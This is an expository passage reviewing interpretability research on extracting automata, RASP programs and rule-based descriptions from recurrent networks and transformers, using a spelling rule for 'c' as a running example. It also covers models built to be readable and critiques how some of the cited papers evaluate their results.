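*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a recurrent network's whole behaviour with a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them after each symbol. An automaton that recognises words with a "c" pronounced /s/ needs three states: nothing found yet, the last letter was "c", and found.

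A learning algorithm called L* builds the automaton using two kinds of queries. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which we can answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string, and if not, where they differ. Suppose the proposed automaton returns to "nothing found yet" whenever the letter after "c" isn't "e", "i" or "y". It would miss "accent", because the second "c" would send it back to that state just before the "e". L* would then use "accent" as a counterexample to correct the automaton.

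The second question is harder because we can't check every possible string. Weiss and colleagues answer it by comparing the automaton with a simplified, finite-state version of the network. They report that this method extracts accurate automata even from networks with large state vectors.

Recurrent networks suit this approach because they update one state as they read. Attention allows patterns that a finite automaton can't express, so researchers have looked for something other than automata to extract from transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The paper extracted simple programs from transformers trained on one artificial task each, and this often worked when the model could handle inputs longer than those in its training. We don't yet know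 whether language models contain similar programs.

### Inflection, pronunciation and sound change

*A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (2017) studied a real problem like the spelling example. It treated a pronouncing dictionary of about 130,000 words as a black box and compared each word with similarly spelled ones to infer which letters go with which sounds. It then checked the results against 100 words with hand-drawn links between letters and sounds. These links have the same weakness as word alignments, since they would connect the /s/ in "cell" to the "c" but not to the "e" that determines the sound.

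*Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (2018) used attribution on models that predict grammatical features from the letters of a word. In almost every setting, the highlighted letters matched the ending a linguist would pick in at least half of the cases. In Spanish, for instance, the models relied strongly on "a" to predict feminine gender. These matches suggest rules, but they show only that the rules are plausible until someone tests them on new words.

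Two studies went further by intervening in a model. In Finnish, some consonants change when a word takes an ending, as in "katu" ("street") and "kadun" ("of the street"). *Do RNN States Encode Abstract Phonological Processes?* (2021) found a few numbers in a recurrent encoder's state that tracked this change. Rescaling them could make the model keep the original consonant. This is good evidence that the state influences the consonant, but it doesn't show what condition triggers the change in the model.

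*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) came closer to finding such a condition. English speakers may pronounce "thin packet" as "thim packet" because the "n" shifts towards the following "p". A speech-recognition model transcribed the spoken "thim" as "thin" before "packet" but as "thim" before "leaflet", where the "l" would not cause this shift. When the researchers replaced the model's internal vectors for the "l" with those for the "p", the transcription changed to "thin". Replacing the vectors for the entire next word had no stronger effect. The next sound therefore seems to be the deciding condition, just as the next letter is for "c".

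In all these cases, linguists already knew the rule or the ending to look for. The same is true of *Ab Antiquo* (2019), which trained a model to reconstruct Latin words from their descendants in the Romance languages and found that it had learned some of the known sound changes. *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025) trains language models to write sound laws as short programs from examples, without starting from known rules. But those programs describe the history of a language, not the computation inside a network.

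### Rules in GPT-2's attention heads

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extract rules from the weights of GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model. The rules describe what makes each attention head produce a particular kind of output.

They start with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. For example, one feature might be active on the names of Canadian cities. They use an existing dictionary of 24,576 features for the vectors entering a head, and train a new one with 2,048 features for each head's output.

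The model's weights then provide two scores:

$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attn}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$$

Here $d_k$ and $d_q$ are the vectors of two input features, *u* is the vector used to detect the output feature, and the *W* matrices produce the head's queries, keys and values. The value score measures how much feature *k* raises the output feature once the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly a position with feature *q* attends to a position with feature *k*. Friedman and colleagues combine the scores into three kinds of rules:

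- A skip-gram rule such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English" applies when both scores are high. The city draws attention from "speaks" and promotes the output.
- An absence rule such as "[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English" applies when a feature draws attention but doesn't promote the output. The output is then likely only if Montreal is absent.
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature in the first layer, for example, tended to become more active as "games" appeared more often.

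The paper's best illustration of an absence rule is a feature that is usually active at the "com" of a web address, which attends to the earlier "://". If the address also contains "twitter", the feature is suppressed. The value score of "twitter" is close to zero (−0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://"), so it does little to suppress the feature directly. But its attention score is higher (0.097, compared with 0.079), and it draws attention away from "://".

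As an invented example, suppose the exponentials of the raw attention scores are 1 for "://" and 1 for all other tokens combined, so "://" gets half of the attention. If "twitter" adds an exponential of 2, the share of "://" falls to 1/4 and its contribution is halved. A heat map of an address without "twitter" would highlight "://" and "com" but would not show that "twitter" has this effect.

#### Choosing and testing the rules

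Friedman and colleagues first narrow down the about 600 million possible pairs of input features. For each output feature, they take the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each key feature, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs in one of two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores. The gradient-based ranking puts an adjustable multiplier on each pair's attention score and measures, on a small set of texts, how much the output feature would respond to a change in the multiplier.

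To test the skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features from each head and used the rules to predict whether each feature would be active at a given point in a text. A list of rules predicts "active" if any pair on it appears in the right order. The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules, but its precision was lower. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Results were weaker in higher layers, which also needed more rules.

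The test was fairly easy. The positive examples were the texts that activated a feature most strongly, and the negative examples were random texts where it was inactive. Few of the negative examples would have been near misses, such as an address that contains "twitter". The paper acknowledges that this favours recall over precision. The scoring also sets precision to 1 when a list never predicts "active", which could inflate the scores of very short lists. The number of examples is unclear because the main text gives 100 of each kind per feature and the appendix gives 150.

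Even an accurate list may be hard to use, because a person would struggle to keep a hundred alternatives joined by "or" in mind. The rules also predict whether a feature inside the model is active, not which word comes next, and the paper doesn't assign words to the output features. In the first layer, the input features correspond closely to tokens, but in higher layers they are produced by earlier attention heads and feed-forward networks, so rules about them don't directly describe the text.

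#### How common are absence rules?

The paper gives three different figures for how common absence rules are. Its abstract reports them for "over a fourth" of features as early as the first layer, its introduction gives "over a third" in a similar context, and its results section reports them for the majority of skip-gram features. A chart in the appendix shows them becoming more common in higher layers, so "the majority" may refer to all layers together, though that wouldn't explain why the other two figures differ. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, but the safest reading is that absence rules are common and their exact frequency is uncertain.

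All three figures come from a rough check. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues checked only the strongest pair for a distractor, meaning another feature with a higher attention score and a negative value score. This shows only that suppression is possible. In practice, 5% to 25% of the texts with the skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor, and the output feature was less active in those texts on average.

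For features in the first layer, they also added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts, and the output features became less active with each copy. This is better evidence because it changes the input directly. But any added word draws some attention, so it would help to compare the effect with that of a neutral word.

### Models built to be readable

Three of the same researchers had earlier tried to avoid extraction by training models that are already programs. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that each position stores a set of named variables. Each attention head either copies a variable from one matching position or counts matches, and each feed-forward network works as a lookup table. Training begins with mixtures of the possible choices and gradually narrows each one to a single choice, so that software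 can convert the model into Python code. For the spelling rule, one head could copy the next letter to the position of the "c", and a lookup table could map the two letters to /s/ or /k/.

These models scored above 99% on five of seven small tasks, such as sorting or reversing a short sequence. On a harder task, listing symbols by frequency, the best model reached 75.7%. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 points in the most difficult setting. In one test, finding names in news text, the readable model had an F1 score of 76.1 and the ordinary one 70.5.

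A program that sorts up to eight symbols was about 300 lines long, not counting the weights of its final classifier. It relied on shortcuts, such as checking for a 1 when filling the early positions. Friedman, Wettig and Chen acknowledge that the programs can still be complicated and unintuitive.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) shows what readable code can add to a test score. One program had to count how often each symbol appears, and it got every answer in its test sample right. But when given seven copies of 4, it answered six. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but could not output "seven" because that label had never appeared in the training examples. A similar model failed on 42 inputs, including some where the right answer was six, so the missing label wasn't the only problem. After the researchers added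 examples with larger counts, all five retrained models were correct on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols, a stronger conclusion than a heat map could support.

The frequency task shows the limits of this approach. The best original program got 82.9% of individual symbols right but only 16.5% of complete answers. It had more than 2,000 lines of code and 96 attention and lookup components. Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes, such as a correct count that pushed the final choice towards the wrong symbol, but they couldn't work out the full algorithm. Converting a model into a program can also greatly reduce accuracy. At one point during training, a model for addition got 90.5% of answers right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2%.

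Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, makes the parts of a language model readable without turning the whole model into a program. Each feed-forward unit combines two numbers between 0 and 1:

$$A \cdot B \quad (\text{“A and B”}), \qquad A\,(1 - B) \quad (\text{“A and not B”})$$

Suppose *A* detects a "c" and *B* detects a following "e", "i" or "y". A unit that is active for "*A* and *B*" could promote /s/, and one that is active for "*A* and not *B*" could promote /k/. The second formula explicitly requires *B* to be absent, which a list of token scores can't express.

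Training has to push *A* and *B* towards 0 or 1, or the formulas have no clear meaning. The obvious penalty, *v*(1 − *v*) for each value *v*, can backfire because its average equals

$$\mu(1 - \mu) - \text{variance}$$

where μ is the average of *v*. A detector that is always 0 has no penalty at all, but it also carries no information. Oskin therefore requires each detector to vary by a minimum amount across inputs. In the resulting model, 78% of the feed-forward detectors were both decisive and sensitive to context, and the model performed about as well as a conventional one.

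People can't always name a decisive detector. Only about half of the feed-forward units produced output that matched a recognisable category of words, and the abstract concepts were the hardest to name.

The same problem appears in ordinary transformers. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, September 2026) found that only a few components are enough to produce a prediction when everything else at that position is set to zero. The main model, which uses the GPT-2 small architecture, needed eight, and twelve models trained by others needed between two and sixteen. But about three quarters of what drives a feed-forward unit didn't fall into any category of words that Oskin could identify from the model's vocabulary. So we can often find the components behind a prediction without being able to state in words what activates them.
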